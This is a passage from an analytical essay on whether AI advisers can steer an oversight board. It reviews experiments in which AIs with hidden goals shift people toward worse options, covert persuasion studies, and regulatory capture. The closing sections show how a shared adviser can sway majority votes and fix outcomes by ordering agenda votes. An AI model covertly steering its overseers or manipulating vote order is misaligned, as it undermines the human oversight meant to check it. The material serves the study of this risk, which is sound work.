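The analysts could look back on a conversation, but some influence leaves no particular moment to remember. In the experiment on faces described earlier, people gave their own answer on each trial before seeing the biased AI's. They called 49.9% of the sets of faces more sad before they started working with the AI, and by their last block of trials with it, 61.4% of their first answers were "more sad". They had learned the AI's bias by then, so even their first answers were no longer independent of it.

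Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot, who ran that experiment, also tested whether people know how much an algorithm has influenced them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, they had people judge the motion of dots on a screen alongside different algorithms. A biased algorithm made people more biased by about as much as an accurate one made them more accurate. Yet people said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, so they underestimated the harmful influence, perhaps because it is easier to admit to having learned from a good source. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* reports that people who screened résumés with racially biased AI models also could not adequately identify the bias.

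People may also be pleased with an adviser that works against them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated their options in everyday financial or emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI. Some of the AIs had a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option and shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% of participants still called such an adviser helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral one. In the emotional scenarios, 86.5% called it helpful, almost the same as the 87.2% for a neutral one.

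People can't rely on their confidence either. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions that they could decline to answer, chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the AI almost stopped declining and were correct about a third as often as people without it, but their confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones helped, though people still declined far less often than they did without the AI. A board member has stronger reasons to be careful than someone answering a quiz, but she may also find it harder to abstain.

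Researchers designed these experiments to mislead people, so the results can't show how common such influence is. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for ones that could lead people to believe false things, adopt value judgments that weren't their own, or act against their values. Another Claude model rated each conversation, and the researchers checked its ratings against human ones.

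Anthropic estimates that about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgments, and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. Mild potential was far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Some users told Claude what they believed or wanted, and it agreed. Others asked it what to do, or for messages to send, and used what it wrote. Anthropic stresses that users mostly weren't passive victims, since they asked for these responses and rarely pushed back.

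Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on distorted value judgments or sent messages that didn't reflect their values, and some of these users wrote that they regretted it. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations highly. This makes sense, because they thought they had learned something and, unlike the users who regretted their messages, didn't know that anything had gone wrong.

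The study mainly measured the potential for harm, and only in consumer conversations. Only some users give ratings, and they may be unusual. Most of the worrying conversations were about personal matters, such as relationships. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of how often advice distorts official decisions, but they are a reason not to judge an adviser by its users' satisfaction.

### What "I decided this myself" is worth

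A statement is evidence of independence only if people who decided independently are more likely to make it than people who deferred. Nobody seems to have measured this for members of oversight bodies, but the experiment with hidden goals allows a similar calculation. If an adviser is equally likely to be neutral or to have a hidden goal, and a user in a financial scenario calls it helpful, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it is neutral from 50% to 97.5 / (97.5 + 86.8), or about 53%. In an emotional scenario, the probability barely changes.

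A complaint about an adviser can be much more informative than praise. In the financial scenarios, only 2.5% of people did not call the neutral adviser helpful, compared with 13.2% for the adviser with the hidden goal. So if a user doesn't call an adviser helpful, the probability that it has a hidden goal rises to about 84%. The emotional scenarios offer no such signal. Still, a board should probably pay more attention to one member who is uneasy about an adviser than to four who are happy with it.

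If a member sincerely says "I decided this myself," she doesn't know of any threat or payment that determined her vote, so her statement is useful evidence against coercion or bribery. It is weak evidence about the adviser's influence because she would have much the same experience whether or not the adviser had swayed her. Turner similarly concludes from the study of analysts that asking people how much they relied on AI doesn't give a full picture of its influence.

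Members can report simpler facts accurately. The analysts remembered most of what they had decided, and the member can probably say whether she opened the full file or asked for alternatives. People are also good at recognising an idea as their own if they both thought of it and wrote it down without help. If the member describes her thinking as she reads, her report is likely to be better than one she gives at the end of the year.

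A voting member can best report whether an adviser changed her mind if she writes down a provisional vote, with reasons, before the adviser says anything. She can then compare it with her written final vote and reasons instead of relying on introspection. But after a year of working with the same adviser, her provisional vote may already reflect its leanings.

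## How strongly do current AI advisers steer people?

Experiments have found very different effects. In one recent experiment, an AI argued quietly against people's opinions for eight weeks and barely moved them, an effect comparable to changing one vote in a hundred. A safety board could mostly ignore an AI adviser's lean if its influence were that small. In other experiments, a single conversation with an AI that promoted a bad option changed about three choices in ten. These results are probably compatible, because people were doing very different things when the AI tried to influence them.

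### A hidden goal without manipulative language

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies for Google DeepMind on public policy, investment and health supplements, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. People first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, for example by dividing an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. About a third then read one-sided cards. The rest talked for at least five turns with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of winning them over to one side.

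The researchers tested two versions of the AI. They told one to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. They gave the other only the goal and an instruction not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The table shows how many people switched sides after getting arguments against their first view from the cards or the AI.

| Topic | One-sided cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI with a hidden goal and manipulative cues |
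|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy and investment, the AI changed many more minds than the cards did, and telling it to manipulate people made no statistically significant difference. On health, it changed more minds than the cards only when told to manipulate people. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training made it stiff on medical topics. People found it repetitive and less helpful on those topics. The health cards, which looked like reviews from other users, were also unusually persuasive.

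In the policy conversations, 30.3% of responses contained a manipulative cue when the researchers had asked the AI to use such cues, and 8.8% did when they had given it only its goal. Screening for manipulative language would have flagged the first version over three times as often, though the second changed almost as many minds. Users rated the two versions almost equally helpful, at 4.24 and 4.25 on a five-point scale.

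Some cues may backfire. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while blaming an out-group and casting doubt on other sources were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the AI may have used guilt mostly on people who were already resisting. Cues are also hard to count. The AI judge that counted them was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but only 57% on a set of difficult ones.

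So a calm, factual briefing is poor evidence that an adviser has no lean, though it may be evidence that the adviser is advocating honestly rather than manipulating. When the AI was given only a goal, it may mostly have made the best case for one side, as an honest advocate does. For a board, this is again the case of an honest adviser with an arbitrary lean.

People's actions changed less than their beliefs. About 15% of those who had discussed a policy with the AI gave part of a small bonus to a matching cause, compared with 12% of card readers, a difference that could be due to chance. On investment, 60% to 62% put their own bonus into the strategy they had settled on, compared with 52% of card readers. The participants were crowd workers and the products were fictional. King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's summary of the work, that behaviour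 in a controlled lab setting doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. But the cards were one-sided too, so the gap between the cards and the AI probably understates the AI's whole effect.

### Advisers that score points for bad advice

The experiment behind the helpfulness ratings in the last section is closer to a board's work, because people had to choose among options. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025; preprint of a paper published in *PNAS* in September 2026), each person made three decisions, either about products such as a fitness tracker or about problems such as criticism at work. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Among the harmful products, one probably didn't exist, another was over budget, and a third had a low price but a costly subscription.

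All the advisers ran on GPT-4o, and each conversation lasted at least ten turns. The hidden goal was a scoring system that gave 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones and none for the good one. Some people got an adviser with the same scoring system and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

In the emotional scenarios, people moved to a harmful option in 42% of cases with the hidden-goal adviser and 13% with the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, the figures were about 61% and 28%, although the preprint's abstract gives 36% for the neutral adviser. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the published paper, the odds of preferring the worse option were roughly five to eight times higher with a misaligned adviser. If 20% of people would have chosen badly anyway (odds of 1 to 4), making the odds five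 times higher would raise that share to about 56% (odds of 5 to 4), which is less than three times as many people.

The list of tactics again added little. The adviser with the list moved about as many people as the one with only the scoring system, but it aroused more suspicion. In the financial scenarios, 29% of its users mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13% for the adviser without the list and none for the neutral one. Most users still called the adviser with the list helpful (79% in the financial scenarios and 76% in the emotional ones). An adviser with a bad goal would probably do better without the list.

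There are good reasons to discount these numbers. Participants made hypothetical choices on behalf of an imaginary user. The products had no names, so nobody could look them up. The 233 participants were split across six combinations of adviser and topic, so each group had only about 39 people. Even with the neutral adviser, participants made a fair number of moves to worse options, which Sabour and colleagues think might reflect biases in GPT-4o itself.

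In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which nobody had any reason to prefer. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered the better fund's share by almost 30. Telling people that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their choice did not weaken its influence. Human advisers with a financial incentive to persuade also influenced people's choices, but significantly less.

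This is evidence against relying on disclosure, which also failed to protect people who wrote with biased autocomplete. People may accept a known conflict of interest as long as the arguments sound good.

The influence also seems to persist when people have a small but real stake in the choice. In Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people picked an eBook from a catalogue, knowing they would receive it. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the titles for promotion, and persuasion by an AI shopping assistant had a large effect on what people chose.

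In most of this work, the researchers gave the model a goal to promote, so the results don't show whether an ordinary adviser would steer people without one. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues tested five leading models and found that their donation advice matched their own preferences, although nobody had told them to promote those preferences. The users were simulated, so the study doesn't show whether people would follow the advice.

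### What makes an AI persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which also appeared in *Science*, is the largest study of political persuasion by AI. Its three experiments, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, tested how well 19 models could persuade people on 707 political issues. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) puts the average shift at around 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Simon compares this to going from mildly opposed to beer to lukewarm about it, while still preferring wine.

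A conversation with a model changed people's views 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message by the same model. After a month, 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight strategies and found that offering a lot of facts and evidence worked best. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from psychology, including reframing an issue in terms of the listener's morals, did worse than that instruction. When told to use facts, the most persuasive version of GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other strategies. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

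The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A board's staff could catch some of the errors, but few people could check 25 claims in nine minutes. A safety briefing is also supposed to be dense with facts, so a board would ask for the most persuasive style anyway.

Model size mattered less than one might expect. Ten times as much computing power in training predicted a gain of about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also had a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, generate at least a dozen replies at each turn and send the one that another model predicted would persuade best. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, level with an earlier version of GPT-4o. A board therefore can't assume that a small or cheap adviser is a weak persuader.

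These were models from 2025 or earlier. Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven newer models with 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI is more persuasive when it tailors its arguments to each listener. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's starting opinions and the reasons behind them, and in some conditions their age, gender and politics. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. But Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sandra Matz and others in which messages written to fit people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the two teams may have meant different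 things by personalisation. Sabour and colleagues' experiment with hidden scores can't settle the matter, because they gave every adviser, including the neutral one, the user's personality profile.

Tailoring the reasons might work better than tailoring the tone. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that people seeking advice on dilemmas preferred an AI that argued from their own values but recommended a different decision from the one those values seemed to support. This preference doesn't show that the AI changed what people did. Still, it suggests an adviser could win over a cautious board member by presenting approval as the cautious choice. After a year with the board, the adviser would also have her questions and reasons from 40 decisions, much more than the models in these experiments had.

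### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert influence under conditions close to ordinary use. Kalla also worked on the comparison with campaign advertisements, which found one of the large effects.

The team built an AI assistant and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. People used it for four weeks, long enough to get comfortable with it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks. For one group, the assistant quietly argued against each person's existing opinion on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It could do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and one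 of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points. Velez and colleagues also treated a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month as if it were a ballot proposal. Stealth persuasion changed about 1 vote in 100, which could easily be due to chance, and the open conversation changed about 21 in 100.

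The researchers had tried to make stealth persuasion work. They chose basic income, an issue on which few Americans have firm opinions and which touches on everyday subjects such as jobs and money, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, and the share reached 60%. People in the group had about 65 conversations each on average, and basic income came up in about two of them.

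The rarity of the arguments explains only part of the result. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who received them was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings heard more arguments, but their views did not shift more. The arguments may have had less effect because they were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. The effect may also have faded quickly. It was about 0.1 among people who had given the assistant an opening in the day before the final survey, although those people may differ from the rest in other ways.

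Weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the effect built up over eight weeks, but small nudges could still accumulate over the much longer life of an oversight body.

People in the stealth group were also slightly more likely than the control group to say that the assistant seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company faces a trade-off, because pushing harder would persuade more people but would also be easier to detect and would drive customers away.

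Simon had made a similar argument in September 2026, two months before these results. He said that persuading people is easy, getting their attention is difficult, and shifting a view they already hold is harder still, so experiments that pay people to argue with a chatbot exaggerate its influence on the world. The field experiment strongly supports his point about attention. People rarely raise politics with an AI on their own. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. The experiment gives less support to his point about settled views, since the stealth effect was no smaller among people who started with stronger opinions.

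The experiment may understate what a determined company could do. The instruction was deliberately restrained, and nobody had trained the models to persuade. The participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have put them on guard.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What people were doing | Did they already have a view? | Effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
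| Velez and colleagues, stealth | Using an assistant for other things | Usually | 0.034 standard deviations |
| Velez and colleagues, open | Discussing the issue | Usually | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Discussing the issue | Usually | About 10 points out of 100 |
| Akbulut and colleagues, investment | Choosing between fictional funds | Only a first impression | 62% switched sides, compared with 35% for cards |
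| Greubel and colleagues | Choosing between virtual funds | Probably not | Almost 30 points fewer good choices |

Covert influence had little effect in the field experiment, but it has had larger effects elsewhere. The biased autocomplete that Dolan describes moved people about as much as the open conversation about basic income did. In a side experiment before their main study, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which either gave a balanced account or quietly favoured social media. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as eight weeks of stealth persuasion on basic income, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

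In both cases, people were already working on the subject when they encountered the slant. Secrecy may therefore matter less than whether people have a reason to think about the question. A stray remark about basic income in a conversation about rent gives them little reason to.

Prior opinions probably explain part of the gap too. The biggest effects were on choices among funds and products that people had first seen a few minutes earlier and knew nothing else about. A voter who hears a new argument about welfare can weigh it against years of experience. But none of these experiments varied familiarity alone, and changes in investments and political opinions are measured differently, so it's hard to say how much prior opinions explain.

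### Which conditions resemble an oversight body?

The safety board in the running example asks its adviser for a briefing on every decision. The adviser doesn't have to wait for an opening that arises in 3% of conversations, because the whole conversation is about the decision. It can also argue openly, since the board has asked for a recommendation, so the trade-off between persuading people and avoiding detection mostly disappears. Each file describes a new system, so the members have no opinion of it until they start reading. In these respects, the board's situation is much closer to the investment experiments than to the field experiment.

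The field experiment is a better guide to influence on the members' general outlook, because they presumably have long-standing views about how cautious to be with AI. An adviser that slipped remarks about overregulation into briefings on other subjects would probably do little to change those views, and might annoy the members.

The two kinds of result would affect the board very differently. Five members making 40 decisions a year cast 200 votes. If the adviser's lean changed 1 vote in 100, as in the stealth condition, it would change two votes a year and rarely change a decision. If it changed 30 in 100, it would change 60 votes a year. Neither figure is a forecast, because many of the board's cases won't be close, and a lean can hardly change the vote on a system that is obviously safe or dangerous.

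The participants in these experiments were voters, crowd workers and other members of the public, not officials deciding real cases. Officials have days instead of minutes, staff who can check claims, and a duty to explain themselves. All of that should help them resist being steered, and it might help a lot. The unnamed fitness trackers would have been much less persuasive if anyone had been able to investigate them.

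But professional knowledge may protect people less on a technical judgment call than on a broad political question. The analysts who mostly followed their AI agent's randomly chosen lean were trained in the methods they were using. Their results may not apply to officials either, but they make it harder to assume that competence is enough to keep people from being steered.

A large effect can also be beneficial. When the chatbot promoted the better fund, it improved people's choices by over 20 points, and a board that ignored all advice would lose that benefit. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging an AI's influence by comparing it with deliberative polling, in which citizens study an issue, discuss it and then give their opinions again. A board could run a similar test on a few of its files by checking whether its adviser moves members in the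 same direction as a full hearing with both sides present.

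## How does influence over members become control of the institution?

An adviser who sways one member of a five-member board doesn't control the board, because the other four may vote differently or change her mind. To control its decisions, the adviser has to push most of the members the same way or decide what they vote on. Regulated industries had chances to influence their regulators in both ways long before AI advisers existed, so human regulators are the best place to start.

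### How bankers won over their regulators

In 1992 Barbara Smiley sued Citibank, alleging that the late fees on her credit card broke California law. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main regulator of national banks, proposed a rule that late fees counted as interest. Federal law would then hold Citibank only to the rules of South Dakota, where it had put its credit card business because regulation there was favourable. Twenty-five states backed Smiley, but the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and ruled for Citibank. In 2003 the same agency proposed to override more state law. It received over 2,700 comments, and the great majority of the individually written ones opposed the plan, but the agency kept the core of it.

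Kwak describes three ways an industry can win this kind of support without paying for it. One is shared identity. People trust members of their own group more, even when the groups are random. Swiss army trainees, for example, were randomly assigned to platoons and trusted people from their own platoon more than people from others. Financial regulators had good reason to see bankers as part of their own group, because so many people moved between the two jobs. From 2009 to mid-2010, 148 former employees of the regulatory agencies registered as lobbyists. Before 2010, no federal agency had consumer protection as its main task, so people who wanted to protect customers from banks rarely became bank regulators.

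Status also matters, because people tend to adopt the views of those they look up to, even on subjects where the admired person has no special knowledge. Bankers were rich and fashionable, and by the 1990s they had famous economists on their side. Regulators who couldn't follow the mathematics of a bank's risk model had to choose between an old rule and a new theory that Nobel laureates supported. The old rule treated all mortgages as half as risky as all commercial loans, which everyone knew was crude.

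Relationships make it harder to act against people one meets regularly. Some federal inspectors of oil platforms in Louisiana had grown up in the same towns as the oil workers and been friends with them all their lives. Much briefer contact can also have an effect. After a meeting at the US Treasury where the only gift was cookies, the blogger Steve Randy Waldman wrote that he felt more sympathy for the officials and had therefore "been corrupted, a little".

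All three pressures can push a whole agency in one direction when its officials admire the same people and meet them every week. Private prejudices would partly cancel out, because some officials would favour the banks and others would distrust them. An AI adviser that all the members of an institution consult daily, and that knows more than they do, might gain some of the bankers' advantages, although nobody has shown that people identify with an AI as regulators do with bankers.

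### Was it capture or just conviction?

A simpler explanation is that the regulators honestly concluded that free financial markets were good for the public. Much of academic finance seemed to support that view, conservative think tanks promoted it, and presidents from Ronald Reagan onwards appointed officials who already held it. If so, the regulators were wrong, or perhaps unlucky, but the banks hadn't captured them.

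Kwak concedes much of this. He accepts that a bad outcome doesn't prove a policy was bad, that the deregulators had plausible arguments, and that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the result.

He replies that we still need to explain why the regulators came to believe what they did. Experts disagreed about whether markets were efficient, yet the agencies mostly adopted the answer that suited the banks. When a question is too technical for people to settle on its merits, they rely on those they trust and admire. Academic criticism had little effect. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. Senior figures strongly criticised him, and the Fed did not change its policy.

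This is a good reply to anyone who thinks sincerity rules out undue influence, but it doesn't show how much influence there was. People have always had friends and admired the rich, so these pressures alone can't explain why deregulation happened when it did. Kwak suggests that they grew stronger as finance became more complex and the gap between bankers' and officials' pay widened. To test the influence, we would need to know whether the same officials would have reached the same conclusions after spending their days with consumer advocates. Nobody can run that experiment on a past agency, but an AI adviser is easier to test because researchers can reverse its lean and repeat the experiment.

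Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, gives an example that he finds harder to explain away. The Securities and Exchange Commission was deciding whom to charge over a mortgage investment sold by Goldman Sachs. James Kidney, a veteran lawyer at the agency, wanted to pursue senior executives. The head of the team investigating such investments resisted, and in an email he described the kind of people they were dealing with as "good people who have done one bad thing". Kidney warned his colleagues not to adopt the thinking of those they were investigating. The email is good evidence that officials sympathised with the bankers. It is weaker evidence that sympathy decided the matter, because the agency might have lost the broader case, as Kwak admits.

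### What researchers have measured

Research on cultural capture is fairly thin. Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Cultural capture among regulators*, define cultural capture as the social and psychological processes that align regulators' beliefs and behaviour with those of the firms they regulate and push other viewpoints aside. They reviewed 39 studies and found seven different descriptions of it and ten proposed mechanisms, which they reduced to five concepts: closeness, homogeneity, avoidance, identities and networks. They also propose 33 behaviours that researchers could look for, which should help a field that has relied heavily on anecdotes.

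Li (2023), in *Regulatory capture's third face of power*, studied digital trade rules and connected capture to the idea, which Lukes made famous, that the powerful can shape what other people want.

*I just cannot get you out of my head* (Veltrop and de Haan, 2014), published by the Dutch central bank, is one of the few attempts to measure how strongly individual officials identify with the sector they supervise. The survey asked 254 supervisors at the country's two financial supervisory bodies, for instance, whether they said "we" when talking about the financial sector and whether criticism of it felt like a personal insult. Most did not identify strongly with the sector, and the average score was 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had worked longer in the industry identified with it somewhat more.

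Supervisors who identified more with the industry reported doing their job slightly less well (standardised coefficient −0.17). This association was absent among supervisors who identified strongly with their own profession. If that is right, an agency could give its staff a strong professional identity instead of trying to keep them away from the industry, which would be impractical.

This result is uncertain for several reasons. The supervisors rated their own performance by guessing what their boss would say, and the questions covered whether they completed their duties, not whether they were too lenient with banks. The simple correlation between identification with the industry and performance was only −0.05. The association became clear in a model that also accounted for how strongly supervisors identified with their profession. Veltrop and de Haan's regression also shows that longer-serving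 supervisors identified with the industry slightly more, although they argue that moving supervisors around would not help because identification doesn't depend on how long someone has been a supervisor.

Cherry and Dannhauser, in *Corrupt or Collaborative?*, interviewed regulators, chief executives and compliance officers. Most thought that the media and anecdotes had exaggerated capture, and that regular contact between regulators and firms was vital. The interviewees are well placed to judge how useful this contact is, but less able to judge whether it has changed their minds, since people are poor at detecting such influence in themselves.

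### Evaluators who work inside the company

The main regulator of a large American bank usually stations some of its staff at the bank. They learn far more there than they could from outside, but they also spend their working lives among the people they supervise. In 2010 a team setting up the new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution. According to Kwak, one of its executives introduced himself to an employee of the bank's regulator, whom he mistook for a member of the team, and the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

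In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why it had failed to see the financial crisis coming. Beim interviewed its staff and wrote a confidential report, which later became public. He found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks and so pursued problems less forcefully. Staff were also reluctant to contradict their superiors, and the search for consensus weakened their findings. One supervisor described seeing capture set in within three weeks on the job. The staff were speaking after the crisis, so they may have overstated how clear the warnings had been. Still, the report suggests that access to a bank does little good if examiners don't feel able to press an unwelcome conclusion.

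AI companies are now trying a similar arrangement. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited bank supervisors as a precedent for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, the next month, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that their access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk team and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. But the company can still require them to remove some sensitive information.

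These terms are better than the old ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have blocked their review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

The first major assessment under the new arrangement looked at how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data over eleven weeks, without payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed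 most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

That may well be a good reason, but readers now have to take much of the assessment on trust. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had warned of this in September. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgment. METR's right to say that evidence is missing, and to describe some of it, helps a little.

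Some early evidence also suggests that the evaluators will contradict their host. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Beim's supervisors had trouble pressing unwelcome conclusions of this kind. This is only one case, though, and outsiders can't see which findings an evaluator softened before writing them down.

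In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers flatly that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. These ties expose METR to cultural capture but don't show that it has happened. It would also be hard to find people who understand advanced AI but don't know anyone who builds it.

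Gyges also complains that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it, which seems right. METR can't refuse or stop anything, so it is closer to an adviser than to an oversight body in the sense used here. Its influence depends on legislators, boards and journalists trusting what it publishes. If METR's judgment drifted towards Anthropic's, their judgment would probably drift too.

### What a shared adviser does to a vote

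One reason to have five members instead of one is that they make different mistakes. Suppose each member of the safety board judges a case correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so that one member's error tells us nothing about whether another has erred. The majority is right whenever at least three members are right, which has probability

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.94.

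Now suppose all five adopt the view of one adviser, who is also right 80% of the time. The board is then right 80% of the time. Over 40 decisions a year, it makes about eight mistakes instead of two or three. Yet each member is as accurate as before, so anyone who checked the members one at a time would find no change.

| Members who follow the same adviser | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
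| None or one | 94% |
| Two | 90% |
| Three or more | 80% |

Once three members follow the adviser, the other two might as well not vote.

The board would still do better by following the adviser if it were right 96% of the time, unless its few errors fell on the most dangerous cases. The 94% is optimistic, because members who read the same file and have similar training tend to make the same mistakes even without an adviser.

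Majority voting can also strengthen an adviser's lean. In the experiment with 50 analysts described earlier, people followed the AI agent's randomly chosen lean on 86% of decisions. If five board members each followed an adviser's lean at that rate, independently of one another, the majority would follow it 98% of the time. The table shows how the chance of approval changes when an adviser switches from opposing an application to favouring it. The last two rows are invented examples of a much weaker lean.

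| Type of case | One member's chance of approving | The board's chance of approving |
|---|---|---|
| Close case, strong lean | 14% → 86% | 2% → 98% |
| Close case, weak lean | 45% → 55% | 41% → 59% |
| Poor application, weak lean | 10% → 20% | 1% → 6% |

On a close case, the members' individual quirks cancel out, but the lean they share from the adviser remains. A lean that moves each member by 10 points moves the board by almost 19. On a poor application, the same lean moves the board by only 5 points, because three members would have to get it wrong. So a majority vote protects a board quite well when the right answer is fairly obvious, but amplifies the adviser's lean in close cases.

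These figures assume that once the adviser has taken a side, each member decides independently whether to go along. Real members talk to each other. If they always moved as a group, the board would follow the adviser 86% of the time, not 98%. A good discussion might lower the rate much further, or one persuaded member might persuade the others. The 98% figure is an illustration, not a forecast, because the analysts worked alone.

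An adviser may not need to influence all five members. If two firmly favour approval and two firmly oppose it, the fifth decides, so influencing her influences the board's decision. An adviser that has briefed the members for a year would probably know who that member is.

### Choosing the winner by ordering the votes

When a group chooses among three or more options, an adviser can sometimes decide the outcome without changing anyone's mind. Suppose the board sends an application to a panel of an engineer, a lawyer and a statistician, who can approve the system with monitoring, allow a limited trial, or postpone the decision.

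| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Monitoring | Trial | Postpone |
| Lawyer | Trial | Postpone | Monitoring |
| Statistician | Postpone | Monitoring | Trial |

The engineer wants as many people as possible to benefit from the system. The lawyer thinks a small trial is worth the risk, but otherwise wants to keep people from being exposed to it. The statistician would like to wait, and thinks a small trial is the worst option because it would probably miss a rare failure, whereas a full release with monitoring would at least produce enough data.

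All three positions are reasonable, but together they form a cycle in which monitoring beats a trial, a trial beats postponement, and postponement beats monitoring, each by two votes to one. Suppose the panel votes on two options first, then puts the winner against the third.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial or postpone | Trial | Trial or monitoring | Monitoring |
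| Monitoring or trial | Monitoring | Monitoring or postpone | Postpone |
| Postpone or monitoring | Postpone | Postpone or trial | Trial |

Whichever option the adviser saves until last will win. Every member votes sincerely, every vote has a real majority, and the minutes would look proper. If the adviser also writes the list of options, it can more simply leave out postponement, and monitoring then wins in a single vote.

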